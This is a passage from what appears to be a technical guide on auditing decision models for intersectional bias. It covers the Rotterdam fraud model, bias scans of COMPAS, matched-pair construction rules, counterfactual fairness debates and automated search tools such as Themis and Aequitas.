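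They first tested one feature at a time. For gender, they made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and ran both through the model. They counted a person as flagged if their score was above the cutoff for the top tenth of scores in the original data. The model flagged people 1.25 times as often when they were set to female as when they were set to male. Changing all the variables that measure Dutch proficiency had a larger effect, with people 2.22 times as likely to be flagged if their Dutch was poor than if it was good.

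The reporters chose combinations based on these results and on more than a dozen interviews with people the city had investigated for fraud. They created profiles of a mother of two with money problems and of an Arabic-speaking man who is still learning Dutch and shares a home in a district where most residents have a migrant background. They then gave each profile to everyone in the training data. The model was almost three times as likely to flag people when they had the mother's profile as when they had the profile of a man with the opposite characteristics. When the mother was also 28 years old, the model flagged more than 28 percent of people. It flagged more than 16 percent when they had the migrant man's profile and more than 26 percent when they had a migrant mother's, which was over five times the share for a single Dutch man.

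The profiles describe a recognisable kind of person because people in Rotterdam have these features together. But the reporters mostly picked features that raised the score individually, so they would have missed any that matter only in combination. The fivefold difference also comes from changing many features at once, so an auditor can't attribute it to sex or origin alone. To separate the effects, the reporters switched the features on in every possible order and combination. Being a woman added 0.022 to the average score of people without children and 0.018 to that of parents. The combined effect of being a woman and a parent was therefore slightly smaller than the sum of the two separate effects.

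When building such profiles, Braun and colleagues found more than 130 rules that link the inputs, such as that a parent must have at least one child, and they changed linked inputs together. They acknowledge that some of their invented people may still be unusual, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The training data also included only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880, even though age influenced the score more than any other input.

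Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021. External auditors had found that residents couldn't discover whether it had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results, according to a report published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city's code included a test for whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city told Lighthouse Reports it had never run the test. After seeing the journalists' results, the city said its own checks had led to similar conclusions, and that it had changed the selection of variables four times before giving up. It now considered the Dutch-language variables an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. It was redesigning the system but declined to share details of the new model.

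### Scanning past decisions for badly treated subgroups

Interviews and complaints lead only to groups somebody has thought of. An auditor who has records of past decisions can instead have a program search for the subgroup that fares worst compared with similar people. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) presents one such search, the Conditional Bias Scan.

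They tried it on COMPAS, a risk score that many US judges consult when deciding whether to release someone before trial. Their data covered 6,172 defendants and recorded each one's sex, race, age group, number of earlier offences, type of charge and COMPAS score, as well as whether the police arrested the person again within two years. The scan has four steps:

1. Choose the kind of unfairness to look for. One option is the false positive rate, the share labelled high risk among defendants whom the police did not arrest again. The scan then keeps only those defendants.
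2. Pick a protected class, such as Black defendants, and estimate each member's chance of the label if race made no difference. A statistical model learns this from the non-Black defendants. It gives more weight to those who resemble Black defendants in other respects: if p is the estimated probability that a person with certain features is Black, the weight is p/(1 − p).
3. Search for the subgroup of the protected class whose labels differ most from these estimates. A subgroup is a set of permitted values for each feature, for example men of any age with up to five earlier offences.
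4. Check whether chance could explain the result. The program shuffles who belongs to the protected class, repeats the whole search, and does this many times. The subgroup is significant at the 5 percent level if its score exceeds 95 percent of the best scores from the shuffled data. This allows for the huge number of subgroups that the search considers.

In step 3, the score of a subgroup S is

F(S) = max over q of Σ [I log q − log(1 − Î + qÎ)],

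where the sum runs over the people in S. I is 1 for a person with the high-risk label and 0 for anyone else, Î is the estimated chance from step 2, and q is a factor that multiplies everyone's odds of the label. Suppose a subgroup has 100 people, each with an estimated chance of 20 percent, but 40 of them have the label. The odds have risen from 1:4 to 2:3, so q is 2.67 and the score is 10.5. If the subgroup has only ten people, four of them with the label, q is the same but the score is 1.05. The scan therefore favours large subgroups over small ones with an equally strong bias.

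The formula also makes the search fast. A feature with 20 values has more than a million possible sets of values, but for a fixed q the score is a sum of each person's contribution, so the program can find the best set after scoring at most 39 of them. It improves the set for one feature at a time and repeats the search from many random starting points to avoid stopping at a result that is only locally best. One scan of the COMPAS data took about 90 seconds.

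When Boxer and colleagues scanned for high false positive rates among Black defendants, the scan identified Black men as the subgroup. Of the Black men who were not arrested again, COMPAS had labelled 44 percent as high risk, compared with 19 percent of other men. The rates were 42 percent for all Black defendants and 20 percent for other defendants, so narrowing the group to men widened the gap only slightly. Among defendants under 25, those facing felony charges fared worst, with a false positive rate of 55 percent, compared with 29 percent for older defendants facing felony charges.

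A different scan compared rearrest rates across groups of people labelled high-risk. Among men with this label and at most five earlier offences, police rearrested 67 percent of those under 25 but only 52 percent of those 25 or older. COMPAS thus overstated the risk of these older men relative to the younger ones, even though its scores were about equally accurate for the two age groups as a whole.

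These results don't show what caused the differences. COMPAS may use up to 137 variables, far more than the data contain. Younger defendants were rearrested more often, and this alone gives them a higher false positive rate even if the scores are accurate. In simulations, the scan located planted biases better than the method of Kearns and colleagues, but the planted subgroups had exactly the form the scan searches for.

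For rare combinations, the scan is most useful for suggesting what to test. COMPAS had labelled 71 percent of White women under 25 with no earlier offences as high risk, against 56 percent of comparable non-White women, again counting only those not arrested later. But there were only 31 of these White women, and the subgroup scored 1.98, compared with 100.9 for Black men. An auditor who could query the model could still investigate by building matched pairs around these women's profiles to see whether race changes the output.

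### Combining personal characteristics with circumstances

A model may treat a group badly only in certain circumstances, which a search over personal characteristics alone would miss. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, tested for this in software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They grouped photographs by race, age and context, such as lighting, image sharpness or whether the person wears glasses. They calculated the software's accuracy for each combination, left out combinations with too few photographs, and ranked the rest.

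On the face dataset UTKFace, one model had an overall accuracy of 92.34 percent. Its accuracy was 86.59 percent in the worst lighting condition, but 65.91 percent in the worst combination of context and demographic group, which is 26.43 percentage points below its overall accuracy. Across three datasets and two models, this gap ranged from 7.51 to 26.43 points.

These measured gaps are probably larger than the true ones, because the lowest accuracy among many small groups is partly due to chance. An accuracy of 65.91 percent corresponds to 29 correct answers out of 44 (or a multiple of these numbers), so the group may have been very small. If 200 groups of 44 photographs all had a true accuracy of 92.34 percent, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 80 percent. Chance alone can hardly explain 65.91 percent, but the model would probably be more accurate on new photographs from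 the same group.

An auditor can avoid the shortage of photographs by altering existing ones. Aslam and colleagues darkened, brightened and blurred training photographs to try to make the models more robust. Doing the same to test photographs would produce every lighting condition for every group, with the same faces in each. For a loan model, the auditor could set the context directly, such as the purpose of the loan or whether the customer applied online or at a branch.

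### Covering every pair or triple of values

An auditor with no suspicion and no data can use a systematic method from software testing and choose profiles so that every pair of feature values occurs together in at least one of them. For the loan model, this takes 12 profiles instead of all 24. Each cell in this table is one profile, submitted once as a man and once as a woman.

| Age | 15 hours | 25 hours | 40 hours | 50 hours |
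|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | married | single | married | single |
| 50 | single | married | single | married |
| 64 | married | single | married | single |

The 12 profiles pair every age with every number of hours, and each age and each number of hours appears with both married and single applicants. Testing these profiles reveals both of the model's hidden rules. When the applicants are 50, married and work 25 hours, the man gets the loan and the woman doesn't, because married men need only 20 hours. The woman is also refused when she is 64, married and works 40 hours, because women over 60 need 45.

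Covering every pair of values is enough here because each rule depends on only two features besides sex, and the matched pair covers both sexes. If the 45-hour rule applied only to single women, an auditor would need to test the profile of a 64-year-old who is single and works 40 hours, which the table doesn't include. Covering every triple of values would guarantee that test, but with only three features besides sex, it would mean testing all 24 profiles.

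Covering pairs or triples of values, rather than every full combination, saves more tests as the number of features grows. Ten features with five values each have almost 9.8 million combinations, but only 1,125 pairs of values and 15,000 triples. Because one profile contains 45 pairs and 120 triples, a few dozen well-chosen profiles can cover all the pairs and a few hundred can cover all the triples.

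In 2004 Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined failures in several kinds of software and found none that depended on more than six conditions at once. This is encouraging for conventional programs, but a trained model may behave differently. Rotterdam's model added up the results of 500 decision trees, so a person could cross the threshold through small contributions from dozens of inputs. Tests that cover every pair of values would not reliably expose such a case. They also treat rare and common values equally, and the auditor has to exclude impossible pairs, such as the 18-year-old in a powerful car.

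Any such plan depends on which values the auditor lists for each feature. The 45-hour rule makes a difference only between 30 and 44 hours, so an auditor who tried just 20 and 50 hours would miss it. *GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) uses two standard software-testing techniques to choose values for tests of language models. It divides each attribute into classes, such as young, middle-aged and elderly, with the model expected to treat all values within a class alike, and it adds extreme values. These techniques produced 37,000 test sentences, of which the study used the first 7,000. A random or deliberately spread selection would have been safer, because the first 7,000 may leave out whole combinations.

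Exact values work better than ranges where a model is likely to contain sharp cut-offs. The reporters in Rotterdam tested 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 days at an address because decision trees split the data at exact numbers, and a range such as 11 to 100 days could include people on both sides of a split. Automated searches, some guided by a causal model of the features, can look for revealing values that an auditor would not think to list.

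### Why the level of the other features matters

Auditors usually change the sensitive attribute while holding the other features at an ordinary level. In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed that the choice of level can create an apparent bias or reverse it. They were criticising tests in which matched pairs of people applied for real jobs, but the argument applies more widely.

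Suppose an employer hires anyone whose total quality clears a fixed bar, regardless of group. The tester controls the part of that quality shown in the applicant's profile. Only the employer sees the rest, which is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The share of applicants who clear the bar is then Φ((profile − bar)/standard deviation), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

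| Position of the bar | Group A passes | Group B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 above the profile | Φ(−2) = 2.3% | Φ(−1) = 15.9% |
| Level with the profile | 50% | 50% |
| 1 below the profile | Φ(1) = 84.1% | Φ(0.5) = 69.1% |

Applicants with weak profiles need exceptional hidden quality to meet the employer's standard, and this is more common in group B because its hidden quality varies more. Applicants with strong profiles fall short only if their hidden quality is very low, which is also more common in group B. A tester who used only weak profiles would conclude that the employer favours B, and one who used only strong profiles would conclude the opposite, although the employer applies the same standard to everyone.

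Written applications don't remove the problem if employers believe that the spreads differ. An employer who interviews anyone with at least a 10 percent chance of clearing the bar would invite the weak applicant from B but not the identical one from A. Many people would call that discrimination too, since the employer treats identical applications differently because of the group. But which group appears to suffer still depends on the profile.

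In 2012, the economist David Neumark published a correction that requires testers to vary the quality of the profiles and measure how quickly each group's pass rate rises with it. In the example, the profile improves by 3 units between the top and bottom rows. After conversion with the inverse of Φ, A's pass rate rises by 3 units, from −2 to 1, and B's rises by 1.5, from −1 to 0.5. A's rise is twice B's because B's spread is twice A's. Any difference that remains after the tester corrects for the spreads reflects a different bar, and in this example no difference remains.

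The correction can also reveal bias that a simple comparison would hide. If the employer set the bar 1 unit higher for B, the weak profile would pass 2.3 percent of the time in A and Φ(−1.5) = 6.7 percent in B, so B would seem to have an advantage despite its higher bar. The strong profile would pass 50 percent of the time in B. B's converted rates would still rise half as fast as A's, but they would reach zero 1 unit later, which is how much higher B's bar is.

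Neumark's correction assumes that the qualifications are worth the same in both groups. If an employer values a degree less in someone from B, the difference will look like a wider spread. Testers can partly check the assumption by varying several qualifications, since each should give the same ratio. In 2019, Neumark and Judith Rich applied the correction to earlier field experiments. The evidence of discrimination in housing remained, but in the labour market just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

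When auditing a model, the problem doesn't arise in its original form if the auditor sets every input and the same input always gives the same output. There is then no hidden quality, so if a properly matched pair gets different decisions, the cause must be the sensitive attribute or something that changed with it. The problem returns when the system also uses information the auditor doesn't control, such as a credit file that a lender looks up, a recorded interview, or the judgement of an employee who makes the final decision.

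The level of the other features can matter even with full control. A lender's model could produce exactly the pattern in the table if it takes group membership as an input and has learned from records in which repayment is harder to predict for B. Such a model treats the groups differently, but testing a single profile would not reveal which group it favours overall. The direction of the difference also varies in the Italian quotes. In 2024, drivers born in Morocco were usually quoted more than those born in Milan, but in the 5 percent of pairs most favourable to them, they were quoted at least €255 less.

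An auditor should test each combination at several levels of the features that matter most to the decision, including some close to the cut-off, and report the results for each level before averaging them. If the system also returns scores, comparing the scores helps most far from the cut-off.

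## Building a matched pair

After choosing a profile to test, such as a married man of 50 who works 24 hours a week, an auditor has to decide how to construct the matching woman's profile. A matching rule specifies which features may differ between the two besides the sensitive attribute, here sex. The auditor can change the attribute alone, or can also change features that depend on it by definition, so that a husband becomes a wife. Under a broader rule, the auditor changes everything the attribute influences in real life, such as occupation and working hours. The choice of rule can determine whether a model passes the audit.

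### Changing the attribute alone

Most testing tools, including Themis, flip the sensitive attribute and keep everything else the same. *TabChange* (2026) points out that even two methods designed to generate natural-looking people build their pairs this way. Flipping is easy and needs no assumptions about society. If the decision changes, the flipped attribute must be the cause, because nothing else differs.

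Keeping the other features fixed is often right. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) describes a search tool that varies sex together with the feature most closely related to it, which in one set of census data was marital status. The search found a separated man and a married woman who were otherwise identical. The tool rejects such a pair, because marital status could explain a difference in the predictions, and looks for a replacement in which only sex differs. Men and women can both be separated or married, so changing sex doesn't require changing marital status.

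"Husband" is different because it also specifies the person's sex. If an auditor flips a husband's sex and copies the other features, the auditor submits a self-contradictory record of a female husband.

### The female husband in census data

*FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a record can mislead an auditor. The study used Adult, a set of US census records that researchers use to train models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The higher income counts as the favourable outcome. One test case was a Black man who worked 80 hours a week as a cleaner and whose country of origin was unknown.

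| Version of the profile | Sex | Relationship | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | male | husband | above $50,000 |
| Only sex changed | female | husband | $50,000 or less |
| Sex and relationship changed | female | wife | above $50,000 |

Flipping sex alone suggests that the model discriminates against women like this one. Once the auditor records her as a wife, the difference disappears.

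A simple points system could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gives 1 point for being male, 2 for being a husband and 3 for being a wife, and predicts a high income for anyone with at least 3 points. Husbands get 1 + 2 = 3 points and wives get 0 + 3 = 3, so the model predicts a high income for both. A female husband gets only 2 points, so the model does not predict a high income for her. The census data contain no female husbands, so no training example would have corrected the model's score for one.

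The opposite error occurs in the invented loan model, where changing only the sex of a husband who works 24 hours hides the bias against wives.

To measure how often flipping misleads, Yu and colleagues drew 100 generated test cases at random and checked them by hand, adjusting whatever other features they thought had to change. They report a false positive rate of 20.4 percent and a false negative rate of 27.5 percent. Neither is a share of all 100 cases. The false positives and the true negatives (79.6 percent) add up to 100 percent, so both are shares of the cases that the hand check found unbiased. The false negatives and the true positives (72.5 percent) are likewise shares of the cases it found biased. Only one set of whole numbers fits these percentages and a total of 100:

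| Result of the hand check | Flipping sex changed the decision | Flipping sex changed nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 37 | 14 | 51 |
| Not biased | 10 | 39 | 49 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

Flipping therefore misclassified 24 of the 100 cases. It flagged 47 cases when 51 were biased, so the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. An auditor using it would have been almost right about the share of discriminatory pairs, but wrong about 10 of the 47 pairs presented as evidence.

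With so few cases, the true rates could easily be anywhere from 11 to 34 percent for false positives and from 17 to 41 percent for false negatives. The "truth" in this table is also one team's judgement, a weakness that a larger sample would not fix. Yu and colleagues do not describe a written rule for the adjustments or a second person who repeated them.

Their own survey suggests that other judges would have disagreed. They asked 17 students to turn a man's profile into a woman's, changing at most seven features in all, so that the woman lost the favourable prediction. Nine succeeded, by changing two to seven features. In 12 reviews of these results, fellow students always called the new profile realistic, but in six they said it was too far from the original, for example because the level of education had changed. The students also disagreed about whether a separated person could still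 be a husband or wife.

An auditor who can keep changing features until the decision flips will usually find a flip, but that flip will be weak evidence that sex affected the decision. The auditor should therefore write down the matching rule before seeing any decisions.

### Listing what has to change

To decide whether a feature belongs in the rule, the auditor can ask whether the record would contradict itself if that feature stayed the same. For sex, the rule covers "husband" and titles such as "Mrs". For age, it covers the date of birth and sometimes other features, such as work experience, because a man of 64 may have worked for 40 years but a man of 30 can't have. Few features are tied to race in this way, so the rule for race is often to change only the race attribute.

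*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) applies a few such rules of thumb and acknowledges that some of its pairs may still be unrealistic. Real systems can need many rules, such as the 130 that the reporters in Rotterdam found.

Sometimes the new value is not obvious. The 30-year-old could have 12 years of experience if he has worked since leaving school at 18, or 6 if he was also a student for some of that time. If the model's decision depends on which number the auditor picks, the pair doesn't isolate the effect of age. The auditor should try several values and report the pair as discriminatory only if the results agree.

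Many profiles are unlikely but not contradictory. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) gives the example of changing a loan applicant's race but not the postcode. Where housing is segregated, hardly anyone may have that combination. But changing the postcode too would change the question to what would happen if race had also affected where the applicant lives.

### Changing everything the attribute causes

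*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) makes this broader question precise by defining a decision as fair to a person if it would be the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group. To work out what the person would be like in that world, an auditor needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature arises from the sensitive attribute and from background factors that the attribute doesn't influence.

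One of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Drivers of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. To put invented numbers on this, let R be how red a car is, A a driver's race (0 or 1) and U the driver's aggressiveness, and suppose that R = A + U. For a driver with A = 1 and R = 3, the calculation has three steps:

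1. Infer the background factor from what is known: U = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Set A to 0.
3. Recalculate the features that depend on A: R = 0 + 2 = 2.

The matching driver has a less red car. The next table compares two premium formulas under both matching rules.

| Premium | Original driver | Only race changed | Race and car changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 × R | €300 | €300 | €200 |
| €100 × (R − A) | €200 | €300 | €200 |

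The two rules give opposite results for both formulas. The upper formula doesn't use race, so flipping race has no effect, but it charges drivers of one race more for a taste in cars that has nothing to do with accidents. The lower formula uses race only to cancel out that taste, so the price depends only on aggressiveness. It is counterfactually fair, but it charges two people with the same car different prices because of their race, which a court might well object to.

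Usually an auditor can't calculate U exactly and has to work with probabilities. If X stands for all the other features and Ŷ for the model's output, the condition is

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every other value a′ of the attribute. The arrow means that the auditor sets A to that value and recalculates everything that depends on it. Both sides describe the same person, with the same x and a as evidence about U.

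Kusner and colleagues applied this to a survey of 21,790 US law students. Their causal model assumes that a student's knowledge, race and sex all affect admission test scores, earlier grades and first-year grades at law school. They tested two models that predict first-year grades. Changing a student's race shifted the predictions of both, including the one that used neither race nor sex. Changing sex made almost no difference, because sex hardly affected the scores and grades in the fitted equations.

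The results depend on equations that data can't fully confirm. Suppose half of the people in each of two groups have a certain qualification, and a model approves exactly those people. Group membership might have no effect on who gets the qualification. Or it might affect everyone, so that each person who has it would have lacked it in the other group, and vice versa. Both cases produce the same data, even in an experiment that assigns people to groups at random. But changing a person's group would never change the model's decision in the first case and would always change it in the second.

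This bears on a dispute about whether the method is worth the effort. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, claimed that every counterfactually fair model has equal approval rates for all groups, and that a trivial change makes any model with equal rates counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied that for any model with equal rates, someone can devise a causal story that fits the data but under which the model is unfair to individuals. The example of the two worlds supports Silva, since the approval rates are equal in both, and it shows how much an auditor's verdict can depend on the causal story.

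Rho and Zhang (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, address this problem by calculating upper and lower bounds instead of a single figure. An auditor can also repeat the test with rival causal models. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes measuring, under each model, the share of refused people whose counterparts get approved and the share of approved people whose counterparts get refused. If these shares change a lot from one plausible causal model to the next, the auditor has learned little about the system being tested.

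### Mapping one group onto the other

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) matches people statistically instead of using causal equations. It uses optimal transport to give each woman a male counterpart, so that the counterparts together have the same distribution as the men and the total distance within pairs is as small as possible.

For example, suppose three women have 1, 3 and 5 years of work experience, and three men have 2, 5 and 9. Black and colleagues measure distance by the squared difference, so the best matching pairs 1 with 2, 3 with 5, and 5 with 9, for a total distance of 1 + 4 + 16 = 21. It doesn't pair the woman with 5 years with the man who also has 5, because the man with 9 would then be matched with a woman who has even less experience. If an employer hires anyone with at least 5 years, the woman with 3 years is rejected while the man matched with her is hired.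 FlipTest flags her even though the employer applies the same threshold to everyone.

Whether that is a fault depends on whether the job really requires the experience. Black and colleagues ran a similar test, using simulated data, on a model that judged risk mainly by earlier arrests. One group had more arrests than the other, and FlipTest flagged 2,572 of its 10,000 members, all in the same direction. The researchers treat such results as a reason to investigate further and don't claim that group membership caused the difference.

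The method is most useful when a model has equal group rates but is still biased. In another simulation, a hiring model used work experience and hair length, and was trained towards equal hiring rates for men and women. It hired 30 percent of women and 27 percent of men. Of 10,000 women, 1,215 were hired although their counterparts weren't, and 715 were refused although their counterparts were hired. Those 715 tended to have shorter hair and more experience than the average woman, because the model had made the rates similar by favouring long hair.

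These counts are approximate. With exact matching, the difference between the two counts would equal the difference in hiring, about 300 people, but here it is 500. Black and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the matching because exact matches change too much from one sample to the next. When they used the network to match two identical groups, it still mistakenly flagged about 3 percent of people in each direction.

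On the law school data, FlipTest flagged 835 people and the causal model of Kusner and colleagues flagged 811, all in the same direction. The agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove either method right, because nobody knows the true counterparts.

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* uses a simpler substitute, comparing each loan applicant with real people from the other group who have similar finances. Both approaches need enough data on both groups. For a self-employed woman over 60, the data may include no similar man, and a neural network's estimate of his features would be a guess. Statistical matching is therefore least reliable for the rare combinations that auditors most want to test.

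### When the model doesn't use the attribute

An auditor cannot flip the sensitive attribute if the model does not take it as an input. The model can still discriminate through proxies, as a hiring example from Akash and colleagues shows. A program hires anyone whose college ranks in the top 5, or whose years of experience minus college rank is greater than −5. In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group worsens a person's college rank by 5 places. An applicant outside that group with 12 years of experience and a college ranked 15th scores −3 and is hired. If the same applicant belonged to that group, the college would rank 20th, the score would be −8, and the program would reject them. Ethnicity changed the decision for 2,250 of 30,000 simulated applicants.

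The auditor could find these pairs because the simulation specifies exactly how ethnicity affects college rank. In a real audit, the auditor doesn't have that equation. One alternative is to change the proxies directly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) does this for software that scores job applicants, by neutralising the features that act as proxies and measuring how much the score changes. This requires only query access, but the auditor has to know which features are proxies. Names in a CV are an obvious example, and the auditor has to choose them carefully.

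If the auditor doesn't know the proxies but has data that record the attribute, a second model can help to find them. Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *fAux*, train one to predict the attribute from the same features that the tested model uses. They then ask whether small changes that raise the predicted attribute also move the tested model's score. Suppose the second model's prediction rises by 0.5 for each step on an index of districts, and the loan score falls by 0.3 for each step. Raising the prediction by 1 takes two steps, which lowers the loan score by 0.6. In general, the estimate is

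(∇f · ∇g) / (∇g · ∇g),

where f is the tested model, g is the second model, and ∇ lists how fast each one's output changes with every feature. A result near zero means that the features which reveal the attribute barely affect the score in that region. A large result shows that they do, but not whether the model has a good reason to use them. Income, for example, can reveal a person's sex and also predict whether that person will repay a loan.

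### Editing photographs

Software that scores recorded interviews or checks identity photographs has no input called "sex", so the auditor has to change the picture. Image generators make this possible because they represent each face as a long list of numbers. The auditor generates many faces, asks people whether each one looks male or female, and finds the direction of change in the numbers that switches the answer. Moving a face one way or the other along that direction produces a male and a female version of it.

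Changing one trait in a generated image can change others. In most collections of photographs, women have longer hair than men, wear more make-up and smile more often, so a generator trained on them tends to change these traits when it changes a person's gender. A change in the score may then be due to the smile rather than gender.

An auditor can remove part of this effect mathematically. If g is the direction for sex and h is the direction for hair length, scaled to length 1, then moving along g − (g · h)h changes apparent sex but leaves hair length roughly as it was. This method works only for traits the auditor has thought of and had people label, so people should also rate the finished pictures for age, expression and image quality, without knowing which pictures form a pair. Both pictures should come from the generator, because if one is a real photograph, the audited model may react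 to traces of editing in the other.

Where two traits are hard to separate, the auditor can vary both. Suppose an interview program gives these scores to four versions of one face:

| | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Male version | 70 | 63 |
| Female version | 69 | 62 |

Comparing only the short-haired man with the long-haired woman would show a difference of 8 points. The full table shows that hair length accounts for 7 of those points and sex for 1. The program still puts women at a disadvantage if more women than men have long hair, but its owner now knows that the main thing to repair is how it treats hair length.

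### Whether race or sex can be switched at all

Some philosophers and legal scholars think the idea of a matched pair rests on a mistake. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that causal models treat sex as a trait inside a person that produces separate effects, such as career choice. In their view, many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status.

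They compare it to being Catholic. A causal diagram could show "Catholic" as one item and "attends Sunday Mass" as another, as if an analyst could change either without changing the other. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, being Catholic would no longer mean the same thing.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44 percent of men and 35 percent of women. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant, and it vanished within departments. A causal analyst would hold the department fixed to isolate the direct effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the idea of mathematics as a male subject is part of what gives sex its social meaning, so holding the department fixed removes part of what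 the analyst is trying to study.

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) add that there is no neutral way to decide which similarities matter when comparing a person with an imagined counterpart. Suppose a lender refuses Nora a mortgage, and she asks whether it would have accepted her if she weren't Latina. The answer may depend on whether the imagined Nora has the same address, schooling and income. They also doubt that race can be changed in this way unless one regards it as a biological trait, a view they reject.

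Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for several more specific changes and note that experiments can make one of these changes, such as changing how an employer perceives an applicant's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed perception of race either.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, offers a better defence. It starts from an imaginary society that Kohler-Hausmann used to make the objection. Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann argued that a researcher who studied only the effect of capes would misunderstand the society. Weinberger agrees, but adds that putting a cape and stick on a commoner would still be a good test of whether pedestrians give way to Royals. The test changes the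 signal by which others recognise a Royal without making the commoner one, just as a tester can change the name on a CV without changing anyone's race.

This defence is particularly strong for software. A loan model receives a code for sex and perhaps the word "wife", and the auditor can change both. If f(a, z) ≠ f(a′, z′), the model has responded to those changes, and the auditor can establish this without settling the philosophical question of what sex is.

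The objection still applies when the auditor must choose z′ and judge whether the difference is wrong. Weinberger discusses a man whose employer fires him for being married to a man. A woman married to a man would have kept her job, which suggests discrimination by sex, but a woman married to a woman would also have been fired, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation instead. The test doesn't determine which woman is the right match. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court chose the woman married to a man and ruled that such dismissals are sex discrimination.

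The two sides are closer than they may seem. In a later paper, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that researchers can test for discrimination if they state and defend their assumptions about what race is and what fair treatment requires. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) propose a way to state these assumptions. They treat race as a summary of more detailed features, much as "red" is a summary of crimson and scarlet. Changing red to blue always means changing some particular red to some particular blue. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, every such change has the same effect, so it makes sense to speak of the effect of redness.

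An auditor can check a matched pair by changing the attribute in several ways, for instance with different names or photographs. If the decision changes every time, the auditor can reasonably conclude that the attribute caused the change. If it changes for only one name, the model may be reacting to something else about that name.

### Choosing a matching rule

For most audits of rare combinations, the sensible default is to change the attribute along with any features that depend on it by definition. This avoids contradictory records and requires few assumptions. Changing the attribute alone is still a useful comparison, because if the two results differ, the model also relies on a linked feature such as "husband". Causal models and statistical matching address wider questions about how society shapes the features, so the auditor should report their results separately.

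| What the auditor changes | Question | What the auditor needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attribute alone | Does the model respond to this input by itself? | Query access | Contradictory records |
| The attribute and features tied to it by definition | Does the model treat a man and an otherwise equivalent woman differently? | A written list of ties | Disagreement about the list |
| The attribute and everything it causes | Would this person have got a different decision if the attribute had shaped their features differently? | A causal model | Equations that data can't confirm |
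| The whole person, by matching across groups | Do people in comparable positions within their groups get different decisions? | Ample data on both groups | Poor matches for rare combinations, and flags for justified differences |
| Proxies only | Does the model respond to features that reveal the attribute? | A list of proxies | Proxies that also carry legitimate information |
| Apparent sex or race in a photograph | Does the model respond to how a person looks? | An image generator and human raters | Accidental changes to other traits |

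## Searching for discriminatory pairs automatically

Once an auditor has a matching rule, a program can build the partner of any profile, submit both and compare the decisions. The auditor still has to decide which profiles the program should try. Since 2017, researchers have written search tools to choose these profiles, and most of the tools work in two stages. In the global stage, the program looks across the whole range of inputs for a few discriminatory pairs, called seeds. In the local stage, it makes the same small changes to the non-sensitive features of both profiles in each seed and tests the new pairs.

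The local stage assumes that discriminatory inputs lie close together. Chen and colleagues note that this is especially likely for robust models, whose output doesn't change much when an input changes slightly. If the invented loan model's form accepts ages from 18 to 80, weekly hours from 1 to 80, and married or single, there are 63 × 80 × 2 = 10,080 profiles. Switching the sex changes the decision for 1,230 of them, so a random profile has a 12 percent chance of giving a discriminatory pair. But once the program has found the unmarried 64-year-old who works 40 hours a week, raising or lowering the age or the hours by one always gives another discriminatory pair.

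The local stage can't search where the program has no seed. If a model mistreats only one profile in 100,000, a global stage that tries 1,000 random profiles has about a 1 percent chance of finding an example. The auditor should therefore choose the starting points for rare combinations. To examine self-employed women over 60, for instance, the auditor can fix those features and let the program vary the rest.

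### From random sampling to guided search

Themis draws its profiles at random and has only a global stage. When an auditor wants to know which sets of attributes a model discriminates on, Themis can skip any set that contains a smaller set already over the limit for discrimination. If switching sex changes the decision for 5 percent of profiles, then switching sex, race or both must change it for at least 5 percent, because the second group of profiles includes the first. Galhotra and colleagues found that skipping these sets reduced the number of tests by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on average.

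Aequitas added the local stage. It still finds its seeds at random, but then changes their non-sensitive features, using one of three strategies to choose which feature to change.

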